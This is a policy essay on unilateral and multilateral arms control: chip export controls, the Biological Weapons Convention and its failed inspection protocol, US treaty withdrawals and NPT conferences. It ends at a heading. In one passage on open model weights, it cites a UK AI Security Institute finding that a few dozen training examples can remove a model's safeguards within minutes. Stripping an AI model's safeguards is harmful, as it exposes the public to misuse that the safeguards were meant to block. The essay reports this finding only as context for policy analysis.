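The United States and its main European allies set up COCOM in 1949 to coordinate their embargo on the Soviet bloc. Members could block one another's sales, but they disagreed about trade with Eastern Europe. The United States kept a stricter export control list of its own, so American companies complained in the 1960s that they were barred from selling goods that foreign suppliers offered. Washington also pressed countries to apply the embargo through a 1951 law that denied American aid to those that did not.

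COCOM ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. The arrangement has 42 members, who agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. No member can stop another from making a sale, and the arrangement does not formally target any country. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can hold up any addition to the lists.

The United States can impose controls much faster alone than with other countries. Most of its October 2022 chip rule took effect within two weeks of release, while Japan and the Netherlands took nine and eleven months to follow. The Wassenaar Arrangement normally updates its control lists once a year, and Russia, a member, has had little reason since the invasion of Ukraine to help the United States keep chips from China. Even a group of friendly countries can be slow. CSIS points out that all 27 EU members would have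 to agree before the European Commission could impose chip controls for them.

Wassenaar's advantage is its coverage. Fergusson and colleagues report that most items on the American list come from commitments to Wassenaar and three similar groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the United States refuses a licence for one of these items, it can expect most other sellers to apply some control to it too. The chip rules went beyond this shared list, so Washington had to find partners for them separately.

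### What Washington can do alone

The United States can probably withhold a technology by itself for a few years if American companies are the only source and the buyer cannot soon copy it. Nvidia's best chips fit this description, and controls on them took effect almost at once. But the controls will last only as long as China lacks the tools to make comparable chips, and Washington cannot cut off those tools without the Netherlands and Japan. It also needs help from Malaysia and other countries with large data centres, since American officials cannot monitor all of the centres themselves.

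Congress may try to compel this help. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach three bills, described in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, to the annual defence bill, which had not yet become law. One would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would require a way to track exported chips. The third, the Match Act, would have American officials negotiate with key allies over chipmaking tools and then apply American controls to foreign companies. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, including those China has already bought.

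The Match Act is an example of bargaining with an outside option. The Dutch government may prefer to help write the rules rather than have Washington impose them anyway. But ASML expects to earn about 20% of its revenue from China in 2026, and foreign toolmakers that fear American controls have a reason to stop using American parts. Asking the Dutch to give up sales to China for security is also awkward for Washington after it took 15% of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales there.

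China can also withhold materials that the United States needs. After China agreed in July 2025 to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies, BIS dropped a new licence requirement for chip design software. Partners would also help by supplying the United States with materials that China might cut off, though new mines and refineries take years to build.

Chip controls cannot recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can then download and modify it, and smaller versions run on ordinary computers. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The Diffusion Rule's controls on weights covered only models that American companies kept closed. Chip controls may delay a Chinese company in training a dangerous model, but Washington would need the company or the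 Chinese government to choose not to publish it to keep it from spreading.

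## Whether others follow the American example on biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and in 2001 it rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty against them. Such decisions can only influence what other governments choose to do, whereas export controls limit what they are able to do.

### Why Nixon gave them up

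On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. His reasons were mostly practical. His scientific advisers told him that pathogens act slowly, have unpredictable effects and deteriorate in storage, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. American tests had shown that a large attack could work, but the United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation.

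Officials also worried about proliferation. A 1964 CIA report had warned that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical weapons. The United States had good reason to discourage everyone from having cheap weapons of mass killing, because such weapons are most valuable to governments that cannot afford nuclear ones.

Nixon faced criticism at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing biological weapons gave him an answer to his critics and let him keep chemical weapons, which his advisers valued more. He does not seem to have discussed the decision with Moscow first, and in private he was dismissive of the treaty that followed. He evidently thought the United States would be no worse off if no other country followed its example.

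### How the treaty followed

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, but the Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft in his 1969 announcement. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that the Soviet position was changing, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union submitted its own draft on biological weapons alone. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical texts in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972.

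The case of biological weapons is probably the best evidence that American restraint can lead to a common rule. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to agree. Its relations with China had deteriorated, the arms race was expensive, and both superpowers cared more about their talks on nuclear weapons. They also considerably weakened the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States itself was slow to be bound by the convention. According to the U.S. State Department, the Senate did not ratify it during Nixon's first term.

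### What the Soviet Union did in secret

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes and factories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

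Soviet officers may never have believed that Nixon was sincere. The United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in 1971, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview in which Sergei Rogov, the director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, said the Soviet military would have rejected American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them.

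Supporters of restraint can say that Nixon gave up biological weapons, which the United States hardly needed, and helped to create a worldwide ban. Sceptics can answer that the Soviet Union, the rival he most needed to influence, signed the ban but its military violated it. Both are right. The violation would matter more if it had given Moscow a decisive advantage, but American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A state takes a bigger risk when it renounces a weapon for which it has no substitute.

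The behaviour of countries other than the Soviet Union also mattered. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the BWC much of the credit. That may overstate the treaty's effect, since the drawbacks that Nixon's advisers identified would have put off other governments too.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium and Bush's nuclear cuts

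Bidgood and Revill compare Nixon's decision with two other unilateral initiatives, using declassified documents, diaries, memoirs and earlier scholarship. For each, they examine relations between the superpowers, domestic politics, the state of weapons development and how the leader announced the decision.

In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared a moratorium on Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join it. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration suspected that he had waited for the Soviet Union to finish a series of tests and wanted to obstruct American work on missile defence. They also remembered a Soviet moratorium that began in 1958 and ended abruptly three years later. Gorbachev renewed his moratorium several times but gave it up in February 1987, when the United States tested again.

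In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove others from ships and take its bombers off alert. He worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal and wanted to save money, and he planned to go ahead whatever Gorbachev did. Gorbachev's advisers doubted that Bush was sincere, but the Soviet Union was in a deep economic crisis and could save about 11 billion roubles by making its own cuts.

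| Initiative | Notice to the other side | The other side's weapons programmes | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, 1969 | None apparent | Soviet biological programme under way | Continued to insist on a joint treaty |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | A letter one day earlier | American nuclear build-up under way | More than 20 American tests in 19 months |
| Bush, 1991 | A briefing and a telephone call | Soviet modernisation complete | Soviet cuts eight days later |

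A country's first response to the other's example sometimes changed later. Gorbachev's moratorium helped revive talks on testing, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of nuclear explosions. The United States also followed a Soviet example. Gorbachev announced another test moratorium in his reply to Bush, which led members of Congress to introduce a bill that halted American tests in 1992. However, the cuts in tactical weapons never became a treaty, so neither country is bound to keep them.

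Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate if the two countries are at similar stages of modernising their weapons and if the first step requires a sacrifice and is hard to reverse. They advise governments to discuss an initiative privately before they announce it, and to show that they are carrying it out even if nobody else responds.

Three American and Soviet cases cannot support general conclusions, and it is hard to tell which conditions mattered most. In 1991 relations were good, the Soviet Union was short of money, its weapons programmes were complete, and Bush telephoned Gorbachev before his speech. Any of these could explain much of the difference from 1985. The sample also leaves out initiatives that had so little effect that few people remember them.

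The response to a recent American pledge was less encouraging for Washington. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. The UN General Assembly took up the idea, but Russia and China reacted negatively. Tong Zhao, one of five specialists who contributed to the UNIDIR study, thinks a sensible proposal now risks more opposition from Moscow and Beijing if it comes from Washington than from a third country. He suggests that American officials let other governments take the lead and the credit.

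### The rejection of the inspection protocol

From 1995, members of the BWC negotiated a protocol to add the inspections the treaty lacked. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had reduced hundreds of pages of disputed text to a 218-page compromise. It would have required governments to declare certain sites, such as biodefence laboratories and high-containment facilities. Inspectors would have visited some of these sites, and a member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation. These measures were meant to make governments less confident that they could hide a weapons programme.

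The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). Compliance is hard to verify because a factory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a cheating government would not declare its secret laboratories. Inspectors might find nothing wrong at the declared sites and create a false sense of safety.

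Protecting secrets was a reasonable concern too. A company's strains and production methods may be its most valuable property, and an inspection of a biodefence laboratory could reveal which diseases an army is least prepared for. The United States, with its large biotechnology and biodefence sectors, had a lot to lose. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified in 1997, deals with a similar problem by letting the inspected site cover or remove sensitive items unrelated to the inspection.

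Mahley said that no change to the draft could make it work. Two weeks earlier, James Leonard, who had negotiated the BWC for the United States, had told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that "our security [would be] enhanced by the completion of the protocol" (International Information Programs, 2001).

Countries other than the United States also stood in the way of the protocol. Iran and several other developing countries wanted it to weaken the Australia Group, a supplier group that controls exports of biological and chemical materials, while Western governments wanted to keep the controls. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had supported the chairman's text as a basis for agreement. This support did not commit them to accepting the text. The Acronym Institute reports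 that some diplomats suspected others of endorsing it to "score cheap points" because they expected the United States to reject it.

Given these doubts, the protocol might have failed even without the American rejection. But the United States also rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol, which left the others nothing to amend. On the last day of the BWC's review conference that December, American officials proposed ending the negotiations altogether, and the conference adjourned for almost a year, as Brugger recounts in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. Members discussed narrower subjects at annual meetings for most of the next two decades but did not negotiate a replacement.

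No country is known to have left the BWC in response. It had 143 parties in 2001 and now has nearly 190. Mahley had stressed that the ban still bound every member even without a protocol, and other governments seem to have taken the same view. Some measures that Washington preferred also made progress. It wanted governments to criminalize biological weapons in their own laws, and Security Council resolution 1540 required this in 2004. The American refusal therefore seems to have damaged verification more than the ban itself, although without inspectors nobody can be sure how many members are complying.

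### Whether the protocol would have caught a Soviet-type programme

The size of the Soviet programme would have made it easier to detect. Suppose a government does illegal weapons work at 20 sites that it must declare because they also do civilian work, and a visit to each has a 5% chance of exposing something. The chance that 20 visits expose at least one site is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a programme with a single site. The true figure for a large programme might be lower, because a cover story that fools inspectors at one site could fool them at others, and the most incriminating work might be at sites the government never declared.

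The 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak would have been a strong case for an investigation. Inspectors who arrived quickly could have interviewed doctors and mapped where the victims had been. When American and Russian scientists did this in the early 1990s, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory. Soviet officials would probably have delayed inspectors, but the delay itself would have looked suspicious.

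A visit in January 1991 gives some idea of what inspectors might have achieved. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes by agreement with Gorbachev. Their hosts obstructed them, but they left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. However, a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain in 1989 and told officials what to look for. Inspectors without such information would have found it much harder to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant.

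Detection would not necessarily have ended the Soviet programme. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk in 1980, but the work continued for another decade. The BWC lets members take a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Moscow might also have refused to join a protocol, since it resisted intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War. The protocol would probably have made a Soviet-sized programme harder to hide, but it might not have stopped one. A small, careful programme would have had a good chance of escaping notice. Mahley's first objection is therefore much stronger for small programmes than for large ones.

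### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, using AI verification "that everyone can trust". The change was surprising because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. The Russian president's spokesman quickly welcomed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged other governments to use the political opening rather than analyse the proposal's details.

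The United States provided few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that it did not submit a working paper to the BWC talks that December. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, spoke at a lunchtime side event. He said that AI could help governments complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification in his final paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI.

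AI might help compare what countries declare with their scientific papers, patents and purchases, but it cannot send anyone to investigate a discrepancy. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the system, which would be difficult if the United States built it alone.

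Despite its welcome, Russia blocked the agenda at the annual meeting in December, so the meeting ended after one day instead of the planned three. This suggests that friendly statements about verification from Russia and the United States mean little until one of them proposes a text. It doesn't show that Russia would refuse a serious American offer, since the United States had not made one.

### The BWC talks in late 2026

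The BWC's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group, with US support, to propose ways of strengthening the convention. The group works by consensus and has been drafting a report that would create one body to advise on science and another to promote peaceful cooperation. A further group would discuss compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding measures. Even if governments adopt the whole report, they will only have agreed to discuss what they were close to negotiating in 2001.

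By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Agreement may be further off than that figure suggests, because no part of the text is binding until delegates accept the whole report. They still disagree over long-disputed issues, including export restrictions and the role of consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

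Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections in recent sessions, but the United States has also caused difficulties. In August it questioned wording on legally binding verification and opposed letting bodies such as the EU pay into a cooperation fund, although every other country that spoke on the fund wanted more donors. It was also the only country not to accept a compromise on how to choose scientific experts. More American flexibility would help on these points, but Russia or Iran could still block the report.

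The working group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, just before the members' annual meeting. By August, some individual delegates were wondering whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it might help with investigations of suspected attacks, but it would do less about secret production.

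The United States could take some steps without waiting for the talks. Christopher Park, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests that governments could publish their military doctrine on biological weapons and explain how they review classified biodefence research. He admits that this openness cannot prove that a country has no weapons programme, and that a hostile government might distort the information. A few countries acting together would achieve more than one country acting alone.

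### American rules for laboratories and synthetic DNA

The United States also sets an example in how it regulates its own scientists, which it does mainly through conditions on federal money. In 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced case-by-case reviews.

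In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Such research can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. He also suspended federal funding for it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. Other governments might copy the domestic suspension, which is unilateral restraint, but resent the funding cutoff abroad, which is closer to denial. Whether they copy the suspension matters because careless laboratories abroad can endanger Americans even if American laboratories are safe. But a government with its own money can continue the research without American help.

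Synthetic DNA gives Washington more influence. Laboratories order it from companies, which can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it. A 2024 American framework would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that made these checks. Britain published similar but voluntary guidance that October. Trump's May 2025 order gave American officials 90 days to revise or replace their framework, and they missed the deadline.

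Even if other governments had not copied the American framework, foreign companies would have had to screen their orders to sell to American grant holders. Companies with no such customers could have ignored the framework, and someone planning an attack would presumably look for such a company.

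## What happens to cooperation when the United States leaves or rejects a treaty

No country appears to have left the Biological Weapons Convention after the United States rejected its inspection protocol in 2001. Nuclear arms control has fared worse. Since 1999 the United States has rejected one nuclear treaty, left three arms control agreements and let a fourth expire, and Russia has dropped several commitments. But Russia was already violating or obstructing three of these agreements when the United States left them or let them expire, so it is hard to tell how much difference the American decisions made.

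| Treaty | American decision | Main stated reason | The other side's conduct | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Senate voted it down, October 1999 | Doubts about verification and about ageing warheads | Russia and China had signed but not ratified | Russia ratified in 2000, then revoked this in 2023 |
| ABM Treaty | Left, June 2002 | Defence against missiles from smaller states | No current Russian violation at issue | Russia dropped START II but signed another treaty |
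| INF Treaty | Left, August 2019 | A banned Russian missile | Russia denied the violation | Both sides returned to such missiles |
| Open Skies Treaty | Left, November 2020 | Russian limits on flights | Russia restricted some routes | Russia left in 2021; other members stayed |
| New START | Declined to prolong its limits, February 2026 | A wish to include China | Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 | No agreed limits on the two largest arsenals |

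### After the exits

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences so that each side would remain exposed to the other's nuclear retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it because he wanted to be able to stop a small number of missiles from a country such as North Korea. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but Russia's parliament had approved it on condition that the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

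Yet cooperation did not end. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a new treaty on nuclear cuts three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. The longer-term damage is harder to judge. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as his answer to American missile defences, but he might have wanted some of them anyway. The problem the ABM Treaty dealt with has also come back. Eliason and Lynch warn in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* that Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, could make Russia and China doubt that their weapons would survive to retaliate. They expect either an expensive arms race or new agreements.

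The INF Treaty was different because Russia broke it before the United States left. American officials publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and spent more than four years trying to get it to comply. NATO governments agreed that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, but many Europeans still opposed the American withdrawal. Eurasia Group's *The end of a US-Russia arms treaty spells long-term trouble* describes their objections as "strident" and says the decision made European leaders trust Washington less. China had supported the treaty, which limited American and Russian missiles but not Chinese ones.

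Within three weeks of leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024. If the United States had stayed in the treaty, Russia would have had to keep denying that it built such weapons, but only the United States would have obeyed the limits.

The Open Skies Treaty let more than thirty countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. The Defense Department said Russia continuously violated the treaty, while opponents of withdrawal said the treaty provided stability and transparency, according to *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*. The Strategist's *Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty confirms US foreign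 policy decay under Trump* cites a nonproliferation specialist who thought Republican hostility to international agreements explained the U.S. withdrawal better than anything Russia had done. The withdrawal hurt European governments more than the United States, which has better satellites. The other members stayed in the treaty, except for Russia, which left a year later after it failed to get the assurances it wanted that the remaining members would not pass their photographs to Washington.

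New START ended because it expired, not because the United States left. Its terms allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. The treaty limited deployed warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them, and it let each side inspect the other, as the Baker Institute explains. Inspections paused during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. Putin later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired.

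Trump declined Putin's offer and said he would seek a "new era of arms control" that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. In April 2026, China's head of disarmament said his country had "no interest" in such proposals, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Putin's offer would not have brought back inspections, so the United States gave up a promise it could have checked only with satellites and other intelligence. But it got nothing in return, and the American and Russian arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

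Eliason and Lynch note that Russia has pulled out of most of the arms control agreements made between the late 1960s and the early 1990s. American withdrawals may have made it easier for Russia to leave, but they cannot explain the Russian violations that came before those withdrawals.

### Whether quitting costs a country later agreements

Averell Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested whether other governments become less willing to cooperate with a country that quits a treaty. He counted ratifications and withdrawals for 2,579 multilateral treaties in the UN's register between 1945 and 2010. Countries ratified treaties 74,255 times but only 572 times left one that other members stayed in. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave, because earlier research had found that one exit makes others more likely.

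Schmidt compares members of the abandoned treaty with non-members that shared some other treaty with the departing country, before and after the exit. In an example he invented, each member joins the departing country in 1.5 other treaties on average before the exit, and each non-member joins it in 1. Afterwards both groups average 0.5. The members' average has fallen by 1 and the non-members' by 0.5, so he attributes the extra fall of 0.5 to the exit. The comparison removes any change that affected both groups equally. He also matched members with non-members that were similar in trade, power, level of democracy and past cooperation with the departing country.

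In the real data, over the seven years after a country left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it than comparable non-members did. The gap was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. Non-members did not change their behaviour. An average treaty has about 25 members, which together would normally make about 368 such ratifications in seven years, compared with about 339 after an exit.

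This result supports part of the argument that leaving agreements makes a country's later promises less credible. Withdrawals are public, so if other governments simply learned that a country was unreliable, those outside the treaty should have learned it too. Schmidt concludes that governments react mainly to broken promises that were made to them. By this reasoning, the United States would lose the most by leaving a treaty that nearly every country has joined. Schmidt also found that the effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members, which is consistent with this reasoning.

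The size of the effect is hard to apply to arms control. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the average mostly reflects trade, human rights and other subjects. None of the five American decisions in the table is in the data. The ABM Treaty was bilateral, and Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties because the register often does not show who ended them. The INF, Open Skies and New START decisions came after 2010, and the Senate's rejection of the test ban was a refusal to join rather than an exit. Schmidt also counted how many treaties countries ratified, not whether they asked for better terms, which is the first effect to expect if the critics are right.

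Another difficulty is that countries tend to leave treaties that are already failing. If a quarrel causes both the exit and the later lack of cooperation, the exit itself may have done no harm. Schmidt checked for this by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. If relations had already been getting worse, ratifications should have begun to fall in those two years, and overall they had not. The exception is that economic and security cooperation may have begun to fall before countries left human rights and environmental treaties.

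This makes the effect more believable, but the test cannot rule out a quarrel that broke out in the same year as the exit. Relations between the United States and Russia had also been poor for years before the INF exit, so a lack of later treaties between them would be weak evidence of the exit's effect. The register also records countries that leave openly but not those that stop complying, so it misses governments that cheat in secret, as Russia did under the INF Treaty.

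Schmidt's main case study is France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Lyndon Johnson told his officials to avoid recriminations, but some of them pressed France for harsher terms anyway. NATO members joined fewer agreements with France until about 1970, but cooperation recovered by 1972, so the damage from a withdrawal can be temporary. Schmidt adds that France's isolation helped the other powers conclude the NPT.

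A country's exit can even improve the treaty it leaves. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that the remaining members often reform the treaty to keep it working, although talks on other subjects suffer. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, finds that public support for global cooperation largely survives an American departure. Announcing a withdrawal mainly weakens support among Republicans, which could make it harder for a later president to get a treaty through the Senate.

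### Whether the NPT itself prevents proliferation

Damage to a treaty matters only if the treaty works. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies of whether NPT membership is associated with less proliferation. Six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The effect of a treaty is hard to measure in these studies because countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 of 100 countries do not want nuclear weapons and all sign, while the other 10 want them and stay out. No member would build a bomb, and the treaty would look completely effective even though it had changed nobody's mind. Researchers cannot learn what governments want by asking them, because a government that wants the bomb will deny it.

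Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in a 2016 article, which CSIS considers the most credible attempt so far. They used a country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons was 6.65% a year outside the treaty, nearly six times the 1.14% inside it.

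This comparison could be misleading because a country's secret intentions, which no data set records, might affect both its decision to join and its later behaviour. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but CSIS still suspects that statistics may never settle the question. There have also been few nuclear programmes, and historians disagree about when some of them began and ended, which adds to the uncertainty.

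The NPT has therefore probably prevented some countries from seeking the bomb. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the one country that has left, tested its first weapon three years after announcing its withdrawal. This evidence doesn't show how American behaviour affects the treaty, since the United States has always been a member.

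### Whether disarmament wins support for nonproliferation

Many governments say that American behaviour affects the NPT through disarmament. After the 2026 review conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called nonproliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin" (UN, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). She told the nuclear powers they were wrong to expect others to keep their obligations if they neglected their own.

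The statistical evidence for this is weak. Matthew Kroenig (2016), in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, compared the size of the American arsenal over time with other countries' proliferation decisions and found no relationship. But arsenal size may be a poor measure of what the critics have in mind. It has fallen for most of the period since the late 1960s, in both good and bad years for the NPT, and other governments may care more about whether the United States accepts binding limits than about how many old warheads it dismantles.

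The record of NPT conferences is mixed as well. The 1985 conference reached agreement when nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed a reactor under safeguards. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) credits the United States and the Soviet Union with putting their differences aside to protect the treaty. The 2000 conference also succeeded, months after the Senate rejected the test ban that non-nuclear countries had sought for decades. The 2010 conference fits the theory better, since it reached agreement about seven weeks after the United States and Russia signed New START. But the 2015 conference failed while New START was in force and working.

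Disarmament may thus help the nuclear powers get a conference to adopt a text, but cooperation among them seems to matter more. Governments are also more easily persuaded to endorse a document than to accept stricter inspections. The Belfer task force believed that progress on disarmament would make some governments more willing to accept such inspections, and Kroenig's result does not rule this out.

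### Who prevented agreement at the NPT conferences

The United States was mainly responsible for the failure in 2015. Arab countries wanted a conference on a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the draft set a deadline for holding it whether or not Israel agreed to take part. The United States rejected this, with support from Britain and Canada. In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement, because the draft referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied.

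It is harder to say who was responsible for the failure in 2026. The conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, told reporters on the last day, "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus". He had decided not to put the eight-page draft to the conference, partly to preserve his neutrality. Viet said more than one part of the text had caused difficulties, but he called one sentence "a very important reason" for the failure. It stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

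Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In the closing session, the United States said it had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that Viet spared both countries by withholding the text, because if he had asked for a decision, one of them would have had to object in public, depending on the wording.

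Iran would have blocked the draft as it stood, but the United States had chosen to single out Iran in a document that needed Iran's consent. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says that the American exit from the 2015 nuclear deal had made the dispute harder to resolve, and that an NPT conference could not have resolved it anyway.

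The five recognised nuclear powers did cooperate well at the conference to weaken the text on disarmament. By the final draft, Viet had removed a call for a successor to New START, criticism of expanding arsenals, and language about no first use. He also dropped a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected. Elbahtimy thinks the deletions left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the draft passed. American diplomats also tried to remove support for the test ban, but failed because other countries insisted on keeping it.

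The United States proposed saving the part on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China refused to split the package. Across the three conferences, the United States blocked agreement once, shared responsibility for blocking it once, and had no part in blocking it once. Different American behaviour might have saved the 2015 text but could not have saved the 2022 text.

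These failures have had little practical effect so far, because members' legal duties don't depend on agreeing on a new document every five years. Elbahtimy finds that argument too reassuring, because he thinks a treaty depends on its members' continued commitment and that three failures in a row show members no longer agree on this treaty's purpose.

### Allies that doubt American protection

American unreliability might encourage proliferation more directly if allies stopped trusting the United States to defend them. The best historical example is South Korea, which began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops. The United States was able to make South Korea stop because South Korea still depended on it. This suggests that a complete American withdrawal would be more dangerous than a partial one, because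 it would create the same fear while removing that leverage.

More recent evidence is mostly public debate. The European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non proliferation regime* links doubts about American commitment to nuclear debates in South Korea and Japan. It says many NATO governments in Europe see discussion of a European deterrent, or of stationing American weapons in more countries, as a logical response to Russian threats and declining American support. Neither step would necessarily give another country its own nuclear weapons. France has announced an expansion of its nuclear programme, but it already had nuclear weapons.

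South Korean voters have wanted a nuclear bomb for some time. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey published in February 2022, 71% favoured developing one. President Joe Biden was then strengthening American alliances, so doubts about Trump cannot explain all of this support. North Korea's growing arsenal is an obvious alternative explanation. The two causes are difficult to separate because a more dangerous neighbour and a less reliable protector both make a country less secure.

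Governments also have reasons to overstate their interest in nuclear weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might have to build its own nuclear weapons. Three months later the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. His remark may have been a bargaining move, and reassurance evidently still worked. There is no public sign that any American ally has since begun a nuclear weapons programme, but a government would presumably try to hide one.

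Doubts about American protection seem to depend more on troops, weapons and statements about alliances than on arms control treaties. The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty worried some European governments, but none of them responded by seeking nuclear weapons.

### The test ban without American ratification

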